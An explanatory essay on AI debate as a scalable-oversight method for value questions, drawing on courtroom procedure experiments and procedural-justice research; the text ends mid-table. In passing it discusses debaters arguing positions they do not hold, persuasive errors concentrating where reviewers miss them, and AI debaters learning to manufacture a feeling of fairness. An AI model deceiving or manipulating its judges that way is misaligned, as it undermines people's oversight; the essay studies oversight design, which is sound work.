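# What courts, competitive debate and deliberative polls show about AI debate on questions of value

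## What AI debate is, and why value questions are hard to test

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which of them argued better. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. Someone who would never find the flaw in a long technical answer may still recognise it when the opposing debater, which wants to win, points it out. Debate addresses a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more than the people giving it. The judge is therefore usually a person or a weaker AI model that knows less about the question than the debaters and cannot check their claims unaided.

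### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning. One model can play both sides, which is how programs learned to play Go. Human time is expensive, so a second model trained to predict people's verdicts can judge most of the training debates.

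*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the judge can assess the last statement and the losing debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each debater makes the argument it expects to damage the other's case most, rather than listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. One short exchange then stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

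The theorem behind this replaces the judge with a function H that runs quickly (in polynomial time) and returns true or false. On its own, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one system may offer a statement x in support of an answer to question q, the problem becomes whether some x makes H(q, x) true, which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the problem is whether some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. If the two sides keep alternating for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is far larger than NP. But the proof uses an H chosen to fit the problem, so the judge's small final check is correct by construction. When a human judges a moral question, we don't know whether that check is correct.

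Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. In the version Carro, Mester and colleagues ran for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the consultant and the judge each had three turns before the judge chose an answer. The difference in judges' performance between debate and consultancy is an estimate of the effect of adding an opponent.

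In the original design for AI debate, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, even the same answer, so that nobody has to defend a falsehood. They contrast this with lawyers and competitive debaters, who argue the side they are given. But their own first experiment, on images of digits, made one player honest and the other a liar, and later experimenters have mostly assigned sides too. In this respect, courtroom evidence is closer to the experiments than to the original design.

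### Lying without an answer key

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent, and each false statement gives the opponent something else to challenge, until the dispute reaches a point the judge can check. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce it. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

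Suppose a town is arguing about the speed limit on its main road. One question is whether injuries fell after a neighbouring town cut its limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. If the first debater falsely says they fell by a third, the second can quote the hospital's figures. If the first then complains that the figures leave out cyclists, the second can point to the column for cyclists, and eventually the first has no way left to defend the false claim. The other question is whether this town should cut its own limit. Suppose both debaters accept a forecast of two fewer serious injuries a year and four extra minutes on every bus journey. One argues that the injuries matter more, the other that the delay does. Neither has lied, and no figures can settle the disagreement. The second debater might win by having the better argument, or because the judge takes the bus and doesn't want a longer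 journey.

It is not obvious what would count as a lie in the second case. Carro and colleagues say that a debater lies when it defends a position it does not hold. They put 300 moral and otherwise contested questions to four language models, kept the 145 on which every model's stance stayed the same when the question was reworded, and ran debates on those. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already held. This definition gives the claim about lying a meaning on value questions, but at best the judge learns from a win which position a debater sincerely holds, and a sincere debater can be wrong. Carro and colleagues note that they cannot compute judge accuracy on such questions.

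Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, offer a different standard, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Under this standard, the right answer is the one a person would give if their biases were corrected and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. A misleading argument is one that such a person would reject. The standard may be coherent, but nobody can look up the right answer, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to remain even then.

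Doubts of this kind date back to the original proposal. Irving and colleagues granted that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still be sceptical that it works for complex moral questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also asked whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

### What the tests have left out

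Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with human debaters and a human judge, because language models of the time could not sustain a debate, and they called on social scientists to design the experiments. They were unsure about the judge. They pictured debate as an amplifier that would improve the answers of a biased judge who was willing to adjust when someone exposed the bias, but worsen those of a judge who welcomed whatever fed it. They wanted experiments to work up to value-laden questions, but the first requirement they list for a useful experiment is known true answers, because without another source of truth researchers cannot measure whether debate produced the correct answer.

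The OpenAI team that took up the call in 2019 stayed with questions that had checkable answers. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They required each puzzle to have one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood it. Several promising questions failed this test because the team, while building the dishonest case, found it pretty reasonable and concluded that the question was underspecified. This filter suits physics, but questions of value normally have a reasonable case on each side, so it would exclude most of the questions one wants to study.

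*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the restriction explicit. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Its scope "excludes questions that involve (some notion of) value judgements." The exclusion fits the rest of the argument, which defines honesty as giving correct answers and then tries to put an upper bound on the share of wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues also think moral and emotional bias is likely to be less common in AI research than elsewhere. AI research seems a sensible place to start, but the exclusion means that the most developed argument for debate offers no assurance about normative judgment, meaning judgment about what is right, fair, deserved or worth choosing.

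Related work from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body where several of these researchers work, has the same limit. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that the quality of an AI system's outputs is knowable in theory, even if no rater can see it at once. In the comments on the institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, someone asked how anyone could verify a human error rate where no ground truth exists. The reply was that larger, more expert teams with more time would help to some extent in some cases. The institute's researchers do recognise the problem. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list plural and contested values as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

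Courts, debating leagues and citizens' panels have used structured argument to settle value questions for much longer than AI debate has existed, and they have no known correct answers to check against either. Irving and colleagues thought that human adversarial debate, particularly legal argument, was a useful analogy for AI debate. To use the analogy, we need a way to tell whether a procedure improved people's judgments.

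### Six yardsticks

The number of people who change their minds is a poor measure of whether a debate improved their judgement. A debater trained to win is trained to change minds, and a bad argument that plays on a judge's prejudice does this as surely as a good one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so the errors that get through may be the persuasive ones. A debate can also succeed without changing anyone's mind, since someone may finish with the same view and much better grounds for it. Judging whether a change of opinion is an improvement therefore requires a separate standard. Six are available, all of them partial.

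*Accuracy on the facts inside the question* comes closest to an ordinary test. The speed-limit dispute includes a forecast about injuries, and a debate that leaves the judge with the wrong forecast has served the judge badly, whatever the verdict. This measure can show that a procedure spreads false premises, but it can't test how the judge weighs the values, since two people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how to weigh the effect on buses against broken legs.

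A second approach is to measure *agreement with trained deciders*, such as professional judges. Irving and Askell suggest checking lay verdicts against known expert judgment, or against the verdicts of people who have had more time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a more pointed test for normative questions, in which two experts who agree are found, one of them has to argue the opposite, and the judge decides whom to believe. A high score shows that argument can lead non-experts to the conclusions experts reach through experience. It doesn't show that the experts are right about values, because training may teach people to apply rules consistently without making them better at judging the rules themselves, and members of a profession can all overlook the same thing.

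If several groups judge the same case without contact with one another, their verdicts should be similar. *Consistency between independent panels* shows that the result depends on the case and not on who judged it, and widely varying verdicts count seriously against any procedure. But consistency doesn't reveal errors that the panels share. Suppose judges independently answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Two such judges agree 52 per cent of the time. Two panels of eleven, voting by majority, agree about 63 per cent of the time, and each panel is right about 75 per cent of the time. If each judge instead has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the panels agree exactly as often, but each is right only about 25 per cent of the time.

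Researchers can test for *insensitivity to irrelevant features* without a view about the right answer. They change something that should not matter, such as the speaking order or the advocate's skill, and see whether the verdict changes. Irving and Askell's example comes from the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and varied whether the name sounded white or African American. The name significantly affected the response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it, so researchers could test whether a few steps of debate shrink the gap. Order effects are a concern for AI debate too, since Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns. A procedure that fails this test is defective, but passing doesn't show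 that its verdicts are right, because it may be wrong in every version of the case. Somebody must also first decide which features are irrelevant, which is easy for speaking order but much harder for, say, a defendant's remorse.

*Gains in knowledge and views that last* means that people know more about the subject afterwards and still hold any new opinion weeks or months later. Irving and colleagues proposed a short-term version, which asks for the judge's opinion after successive statements. They reasoned that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end. A lasting change is less likely to be just an effect of the last speech. It may still not be a change for the better, because the effects of propaganda can last too, and people can learn a good deal from a one-sided selection of true facts.

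The last is *acceptance of the process as fair*, especially by those who lost. Courts and assemblies have to produce decisions that people will accept, and on contested values that may be much of what we can reasonably ask of them. But acceptance is weak evidence that a decision is correct, because people can feel fairly treated by a procedure that misled them. AI debaters rewarded for a judge's approval could learn to produce that feeling.

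### Argument to a judge, and discussion among judges

The human cases mix advocacy and deliberation, while AI debate in its basic form is pure advocacy. In advocacy, people who will not make the decision address those who will. In deliberation, the people deciding talk to one another, and any of them may concede a point or change sides. In the holiday example, a debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they go.

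In a jury trial, lawyers address the jurors in open court, and then the jurors argue among themselves in private. Deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they study an issue, also combine questions to competing experts with small-group discussion. When opinions shift in such a setting, the speeches, the discussion or the reading beforehand may have caused it. UK AISI lists the two activities as separate research problems, one about raters who discuss their preferences before scoring an output and the other about two copies of a model that criticise each other. Irving and Askell also ask whether several people talking an answer through would judge better than a simple majority vote. So if jurors change their minds after the lawyers have finished, that is evidence about how to assemble a panel of judges for AI debate, but little evidence of how the debaters'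 arguments would affect one judge reading alone.

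## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether opposing advocates or an investigating judge comes closer to the truth. In the early 1970s, a group at the University of North Carolina, led by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, tested the question in laboratory experiments. They kept the case the same and varied who presented it, much as experimenters on AI debate do now.

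### How the two procedures work

In an adversarial procedure, each party's advocate gathers evidence and presents that side's case to a neutral decider. In an inquisitorial procedure, the court, or an investigator working for it, gathers and presents the evidence. The two differ most clearly in how they treat witnesses, which the legal scholar Damaska describes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). In the inquisitorial courts of continental Europe, witnesses are considered the court's. The judge, who has read a file summarising what each witness is likely to know, asks for the story in the witness's own words and then asks questions. The lawyers may then add a few of their own. A lawyer who rehearses a witness beforehand comes close to committing a crime. The two sides argue openly only once the evidence is in, and the defence speaks last.

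In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after its lawyer has gone over the testimony with them. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines them. The judge or jury mostly listens, and a judge who intervenes too much risks reversal on appeal.

Damaska expected both procedures to produce errors. A judge who has read the file starts with a theory of the case and may more readily notice answers that fit it. The adversarial decider can suspend judgment for longer, but hears only what one side or the other finds useful. A coached witness may fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to want, and later mistake the additions for real memories. Cross-examination can also make a reliable witness look doubtful. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* uses a mathematical model in which the cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the other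 side has withheld something. In their model, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

AI debate is adversarial in this sense, but consultancy is not inquisitorial, because a consultant argues for a side and an investigating judge does not. A win for adversarial procedure in these experiments would therefore show that two partisans work better than a neutral summary, not that debate works better than consultancy. A neutral summary is probably harder to beat than consultancy.

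### Two presenters against one

In a 1972 study of bias in the *Harvard Law Review*, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation keeps deciders from jumping to a familiar conclusion before they know the case. College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern brawl. The defendant had answered an assault with force, and the students had to decide whether this went beyond lawful self-defence. The experimenters wrote fifty short factual statements, half suggesting that the force was justified and half suggesting that it wasn't.

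Half the students first heard a series of other cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct, so they came to expect guilt. Every student then heard the same fifty statements. In the inquisitorial version, one person read them all. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements and another, at a table marked "defense", read the favourable ones.

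Among students who had been given no expectation about the case, the number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts. Among those led to expect guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty when one person, rather than two, had read all the statements. The gap was widest halfway through, when the students had heard only the incriminating statements. Damaska reports that the difference was statistically significant but doesn't give the number of verdicts, so we can't tell how many a second presenter would change.

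Diamond and Zeisel offer a possible explanation in *Book Review* (1977), a critique of the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments. Listeners may discount what they hear from a speaker they know is partisan, and resist a single presenter less because that presenter seems balanced. If this is right, the protection comes from distrust, and a distrustful judge will discount true statements along with misleading ones. The students also gave more weight to whichever side spoke last, an order effect like the one Carro and colleagues found among AI debaters.

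The experiment measured whether students' verdicts were insensitive to an irrelevant feature, namely what they had heard about other cases. The design did not establish whether the defendant had acted lawfully, so, as Damaska pointed out, the students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have reached the wrong verdict. He also objected to the perfectly balanced evidence, comparing the situation to that of a donkey between two equal haystacks, which needs a push to move. In a lopsided case, or under a standard of reasonable doubt, the second presenter might have made no difference.

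Damaska's main complaint was that the students never weighed any evidence. They took fifty statements as true and decided whether the force was justified. He thought this resembled closing argument more than the presentation of evidence, and concluded that the study showed nothing about which procedure finds the truth. This seems right as a criticism of a study about fact-finding, but it also means that the experimenters had tested normative judgment, more or less by accident. The students had agreed facts and had to judge what was reasonable, which is very close to deciding whether a town should cut its speed limit once everyone accepts the forecast. The study is therefore some evidence that labelled advocates reduce the influence of a prior expectation on a finely balanced judgment of this kind.

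### Buying facts

Supporters of adversarial procedure also claim that partisan lawyers find more evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students playing attorneys. In the case they worked on, Zemp knocks down his friend Adams in a tavern and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp with a piece of glass. The students sat in separate cubicles and had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points. Each fact cost more than the last, and the students believed that their remaining points would partly determine their pay. Each student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

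Half the students had a "client-centered" role, in which their pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The other half had a "court-centered" role, in which they were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student found to favour that student's side. Two client-centred students made an adversarial pair, two court-centred students made an inquisitorial pair, and one of each made a mixed pair, which Lind and colleagues likened to a German criminal court.

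Client-centred and court-centred students bought similar numbers of facts when the evidence was balanced or favourable. Client-centred students bought significantly more only when three-quarters of the facts were going against them, averaging 24.5 to 27.5 facts compared with 19 to 21.5 for court-centred students. The two groups differed far more in what they passed on. Client-centred students passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while court-centred students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found.

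| Mix of facts found | Mix presented by inquisitorial pairs | Mix presented by mixed pairs (partisan's side first) | Mix presented by adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

Adversarial pairs thus skewed the evidence only when it was uneven, and always towards the weaker side. The average purchases roughly explain this. The student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about seven, were favourable. The opponent bought 17, and three-quarters of them, about thirteen, were favourable. If each student passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would receive seven out of twenty for the weaker side, or 35 per cent, very close to what Lind and colleagues observed. If both had bought the same number, the figure would have been 25 per cent. The total number of distinct facts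 presented to the judge was about the same under every system.

Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this skew, because the evidence found first may be unrepresentative. Suppose all the evidence in a case is evenly split, but early searching turns up a 25–75 mix. An inquisitorial report leaves the judge 25 percentage points from the true balance, and an adversarial one only 14. If the full evidence is also 25–75, the inquisitorial report is exact and the adversarial one is 11 points out. The skew therefore helps only when the early evidence is misleading, and the judge usually doesn't know whether it is.

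Similarly, a debater defending the less promising side of a moral question could work harder, making the contest look closer to the judge than the arguments warrant. This is useful if the position looked weak only because few people had defended it, but it misleads the judge if there is little to be said for the position.

The way advocates select evidence can change the verdict even when both sides work equally hard. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court as one that compares the best piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court as one that averages all the evidence. Suppose there are seven pieces of evidence, scored from −10 (strongly for the defendant) to +10 (strongly for the plaintiff), with the values −8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The average is +2, so the inquisitorial court finds for the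 plaintiff. The best pieces from each side, +7 and −8, add up to −1, so the adversarial court finds for the defendant. Kobayashi and Froeb nevertheless conclude that neither system is always better, because the parties know more about their dispute than a neutral investigator does.

The 1973 experimenters were surprised that client-centred students disclosed slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral opponent. Lind and colleagues suggested that the contest made these students mistake damaging facts for helpful ones. As some support for this, they found that students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to disclose more unfavourable facts. Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might instead have disclosed them as a tactic, as a defence lawyer does by raising a client's criminal record before the prosecutor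 can.

The two explanations have different implications for AI debate. If disclosure is a tactic, having an opponent gives the advocate a reason to be candid, as proponents of debate hope. If it is a misreading, competition has impaired the advocate's own understanding of the case. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, lends some support to the second explanation by arguing that playing an adversarial role pulls legal actors' interpretations and beliefs towards that role. If AI debaters are prone to the same bias, Carro and colleagues' definition of lying would apply much less often, because a debater that had argued itself into a position would believe what it was defending.

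### When one side holds the decisive fact

Unlike the 1972 study, later experiments had a correct verdict and an inquisitor who asked questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues had participants, mostly university students, play two parties and a referee. The parties competed for a sum of money. One of them, "Mr. Wrong", knew a hidden fact that, under a simple rule, entitled the other, "Mr. Right", to the whole sum. The referee earned most by deciding correctly. In the adversarial version, the parties did all the questioning and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee did all the questioning and the parties could only answer.

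*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results, which depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the damaging information, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When the information was correlated, meaning that Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

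An invented case shows how this could happen. A buyer wants a refund for a boiler that failed. The seller insists that it was sound when it left the warehouse, but a mechanic had found a crack before delivery. Suppose nobody may lie, but nobody has to volunteer information. There is time for eight questions, and the decisive fact could fall under any of twenty headings.

With private information, the buyer doesn't know that a mechanic was involved. An inquisitorial judge can put all eight questions to the seller and has an 8 in 20 chance, or 40 per cent, of choosing the right heading. In the adversarial version the buyer and the seller get four questions each, and the seller won't use any to expose the crack, so the buyer's chance is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent.

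When information is correlated, the buyer has seen a mechanic's van in the delivery photographs. This narrows the search to five headings, so the buyer's four questions have an 80 per cent chance of success. The judge doesn't know about the van, and unless a question happens to bring it up, the judge's chance stays at 40 per cent. An opponent is valuable here because they know where to look. American courts let each side demand documents from the other before trial, which can supply such clues. Whether AI debaters have equal access to the evidence will matter for the same reason.

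Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the hidden fact stayed hidden. They were testing a prediction from Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. In Shin's model, adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can draw an inference when a party produces no evidence. Suppose a seller is equally likely to be in the right or in the wrong. A seller in the right would have proof 80 per cent of the time and always show it, while a seller in the wrong would never have any. If the seller produces nothing, the chance that the seller is in the right falls from one in two to one in six.

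The people playing referee didn't reason this way. When the fact did not come out, the inquisitorial referees decided more accurately than the adversarial ones, who leaned more towards splitting the money equally, as another economic model had predicted. An equal split was always wrong, because the right answer gave all the money to one party.

Not all the later evidence favours inquisitorial procedure. Guerra and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins in which competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved the decisions of the people who relied on them.

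Guerra and colleagues' own experiment concerned the cost of litigation. In their model, two parties fight over damages by spending money at trial, and the party in the right gets a head start that grows with the judge's involvement. If the damages are 100 and the head start is 25, the parties should spend 75 between them, and the party in the right should win about 53 per cent of the time. With a head start of 75, they should spend only 25, and the party in the right should win about 78 per cent of the time. The participants did spend less when the judge was more involved, and careful defendants won more often. But the head start rests on the assumption that the judge's own inquiries point the right way, so much of the inquisitorial advantage is built into the model. With no head start, each party has an even chance of winning, whatever the merits. In these terms, the claim that lying is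 harder than refuting a lie means that an honest debater has a head start even with a passive judge.

### Objections to the laboratory courts

According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker claimed that adversarial procedure is better both at establishing the facts and at combating bias. The claim about facts goes beyond what the two studies above show. Judges in the bias study had no facts to establish, and the fact-buying study found no general advantage in investigation.

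Critics also doubted that the experiments represented inquisitorial procedure fairly. Damaska considered it essential to inquisitorial procedure that the decider actively develops the evidence, but in the 1972 study the students only listened under both systems. The single presenter also kept the favourable and damaging statements in separate groups, as two advocates would. Diamond and Zeisel objected that other experiments in the programme went too far the other way, with judges who got information only by asking questions themselves, and called the results "parodies of the real world". Real continental trials have opposing lawyers who suggest evidence and ask questions, and some American judges keep firm control of their courtrooms. Comparing two extremes can't show which real system is better, and the best arrangement may lie between them.

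Diamond and Zeisel also doubted whether college students could represent the adult population, and whether a student with one case behaves like a lawyer with fifty. A busy public defender whose case looks hopeless may well negotiate a plea and spend the time on a client with better prospects. That would remove the extra searching that produced the skew in 1973. Caseloads matter less for AI debaters, which can pursue a weak case without neglecting another client, but the doubt about students still applies because the students in the bias study acted as non-expert judges.

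Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson published a critique of the programme in 1979. Lind and Walker replied that such experiments test a theory, so they need to contain the theory's variables but need not look like a court. In *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* (1981), Anderson and Hayden accepted that experiments could legitimately be used this way, but denied that researchers could rely on this defence and then recommend changes to real procedures. They added that experiments cannot reveal a limit they never test. If a theory holds for accident cases but fails for contract cases, and every experiment uses an accident case, the theory will appear to hold for all cases.

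Anderson and Hayden were directly criticizing a study of plea bargaining by Pauline Houlden, who had questioned both prison inmates and undergraduates and found that their answers differed in several respects. Houlden (1981) replied in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions* that the critics had misunderstood both the nature of theory and Lind and Walker's account of when research needs to copy reality. Anderson and Hayden seem to be right on the narrow point about limits. How to judge a brawl is one kind of normative question, and nobody in this programme checked whether a second presenter has the same effect on other kinds, such as the ethics of assisted dying.

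The programme repeated some of its work in France, Germany and England, where students preferred adversarial procedure, as the Americans had. Independent work on accuracy is scarcer. In 2022 Guerra and colleagues knew of only four earlier experiments comparing how well the two systems find facts, including the 1972 study.

Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list everything a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and then be examined under each procedure, before some judges who had been led to expect guilt and others who had not. The researchers would compare the judges' findings with the list. This would measure accuracy properly, but Damaska doubted that it would end the argument, because judges in the two systems may not be looking for the same truth. Continental judges apply precise rules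 from a code and need a narrow set of facts. Anglo-American judges reason from precedents and want the particulars of the case, in which fact and value are mixed and "there is more than one side to every story." Findings under one procedure may be more precise partly because the judge has a narrower question to answer. The film also could not show whether the driver had taken as much care as the law demands, although it would show how fast the car was going. Damaska argued that on that issue "true" can only mean correct within a given framework of legal standards.

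### Questions with no hidden fact

Thibaut and Walker later made a similar distinction. As Sevier (2020) recounts in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they divided disputes into cognitive conflicts, which turn on what is true, and conflicts of interest, which turn on a just division between the parties. They matched inquisitorial procedure to the first and adversarial procedure to the second. This gives little support for using AI debate on value questions, because their thinking centred on the control that disputants have over their own case. In an AI debate about a speed limit, the people affected by the limit control neither side, and the debaters are not affected by it.

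Block and colleagues' results apply most directly to the factual parts of a value question. If one debater knows of hospital figures that undermine its case, it matters a great deal whether the other has a clue that they exist. Once the figures are known and the dispute is about how to weigh injuries against delays, there is no Mr. Wrong, because no undiscovered fact would settle who should win. The tendency to split the difference also becomes harder to assess. A limit of 40 kilometres an hour might be the sensible compromise between 30 and 50, or the judge might choose it to avoid deciding between two good speakers.

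The experiments from the 1970s are easier to adapt, since neither needed a correct verdict. Researchers could give judges a prior leaning on a moral question, present identical considerations through one neutral AI system or two opposed ones, and measure how much of the leaning remains. In the study of fact-buying, eight law students rated beforehand how far each fact favoured Adams or Zemp. Independent raters could do the same for moral considerations, and researchers could then compare the mix that debaters find with the mix that reaches the judge. Counting the considerations on each side could mislead, because a single strong reason can outweigh a dozen weak ones.

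## Why people accept verdicts from adversarial procedures

Thibaut and Walker's group also studied how people on trial see the process. They found that people judge a decision partly by how it was made, and may accept one that goes against them if the process seemed fair. Psychologists call this perceived fairness procedural justice, and the last of the six yardsticks measures it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of similar findings from lawsuits, police stops and workplaces.

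### Students on trial

In a 1974 experiment, Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut had students play defendants accused of business espionage. According to Diamond and Zeisel, the experimenters led some defendants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and gave the rest no indication. Each defendant then had an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Defendants and observers both preferred the adversarial trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) summarise the early work as showing that people consider a procedure fairer if they can express their views and argue their case, even when the outcome is poor.

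An adversarial trial can make a verdict look more accurate even to someone who knows the truth. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 male students faced a charge they knew was false. Each went through an adversarial or a non-adversarial trial, and the experimenters then told him that he had been found innocent or guilty. The men rated the verdict as fairer, more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversarial trial. But because all of them were innocent, an acquittal was correct and a conviction wrong after either kind of trial.

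Adversarial and inquisitorial trials differ in several ways, so LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, added the differences one at a time. The defendants were 99 male undergraduates who thought they were innocent, and another 124 students watched. In the first version, a single attorney investigated for the court. The second had two attorneys, both working for the court. In the third, the defendant had an attorney on his side, and in the fourth he also chose that attorney. Defendants were significantly more satisfied than under the single investigator only when all three features were present, and the same was true of satisfaction with guilty verdicts. Adding the second attorney was enough to raise observers' satisfaction, and the other two features made no significant difference to them.

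Diamond and Zeisel, describing the study as it appears in Thibaut and Walker's book, say instead that each feature raised defendants' satisfaction by the same amount. The two accounts are compatible. Suppose each feature adds one point on some scale, but with groups of about 25 defendants, only a difference of at least 2.5 points is statistically significant. Only the three features combined, which add three points, would then produce a significant difference.

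People with real claims seem to want similar things to students in mock trials, who have little at stake. New Jersey introduced non-binding arbitration for motor accident claims worth up to $15,000, hoping to reduce its courts' workload. As MacCoun recounts, the share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent, because many people who would have settled now chose a hearing. They said that telling their side mattered more than winning or saving money. In a study of arbitration in federal courts, whether litigants accepted an award was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47, where zero means no relationship) than to the size of the award (0.20).

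### Control or respect

Thibaut and Walker explained these preferences by how much control each procedure gives the parties. Decision control is the power to shape the result directly, and process control is influence over the evidence and arguments the decider hears. People who bargain keep both. In an adversarial trial they give up decision control but keep process control, and before an autocratic judge they have neither. In Thibaut and Walker's account, people value process control because it is the best remaining way to get a good result once someone else makes the decision.

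The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, usually called the relational model. People depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of their standing in the group. A neutral procedure, a trustworthy decision-maker and polite treatment all suggest that they count as full members. MacCoun mentions a strip-club owner in Los Angeles whose lawyer addressed the city council while its members visibly ignored the lawyer. On Thibaut and Walker's account, the owner's complaint is that he lost a chance to persuade the council, whereas under the relational model he would have reason to resent the insult even if nothing his lawyer said could have changed the vote.

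An experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley published in 1990 comes closest to separating the two explanations. As MacCoun describes it, students worked on a task and the experimenter decided how much they had to do. One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding provisional target, gave their opinions and received a target closer to what they wanted. A third group heard that the target was final, gave their opinions anyway, and then heard the experimenter repeat it. The second group rated the process fairest, but the third group still rated it fairer than the group with no say did.

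Real control over the decision can't fully explain this result, since the students who spoke too late had none. But they felt that they had more control than the silent group did, and some may have wrongly believed that they had influenced the target. Imagined control therefore remains a possible explanation. The second group's higher ratings are ambiguous too, because those students also got an easier target.

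In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, fairness ratings depended on whether people had the opportunity to speak, not on whether they used it. This fits the relational model quite well, since an invitation to speak can show respect even to someone who declines it. But people may also value a chance to affect the result even if they don't use it.

Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) grant that each model has some support. MacCoun reports their finding that which one fits better depends on when researchers ask. People choosing a procedure in advance want the one most likely to give them a good result, but after going through a procedure they judge it by how they were treated. Surveys taken before and after an AI debate might therefore measure different things.

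### Perceived truth and perceived justice

People may find a procedure the fairest without thinking it is the best at finding facts. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that people see adversarial procedure as producing more justice than truth, and inquisitorial procedure as doing the reverse. Litigants' ratings of the adversarial system also depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while ratings of the inquisitorial system did not. This casts some doubt on the idea that adversarial procedure is especially good at getting losers to accept defeat.

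In his 2020 follow-up, Sevier had 198 Americans read about a woman suing a drug company over an antibiotic that she said had made her ill. Half read that the parties would call and question the witnesses, and the other half read that the judge would. Their average ratings, on seven-point scales, were as follows.

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 5.08 | 3.67 |
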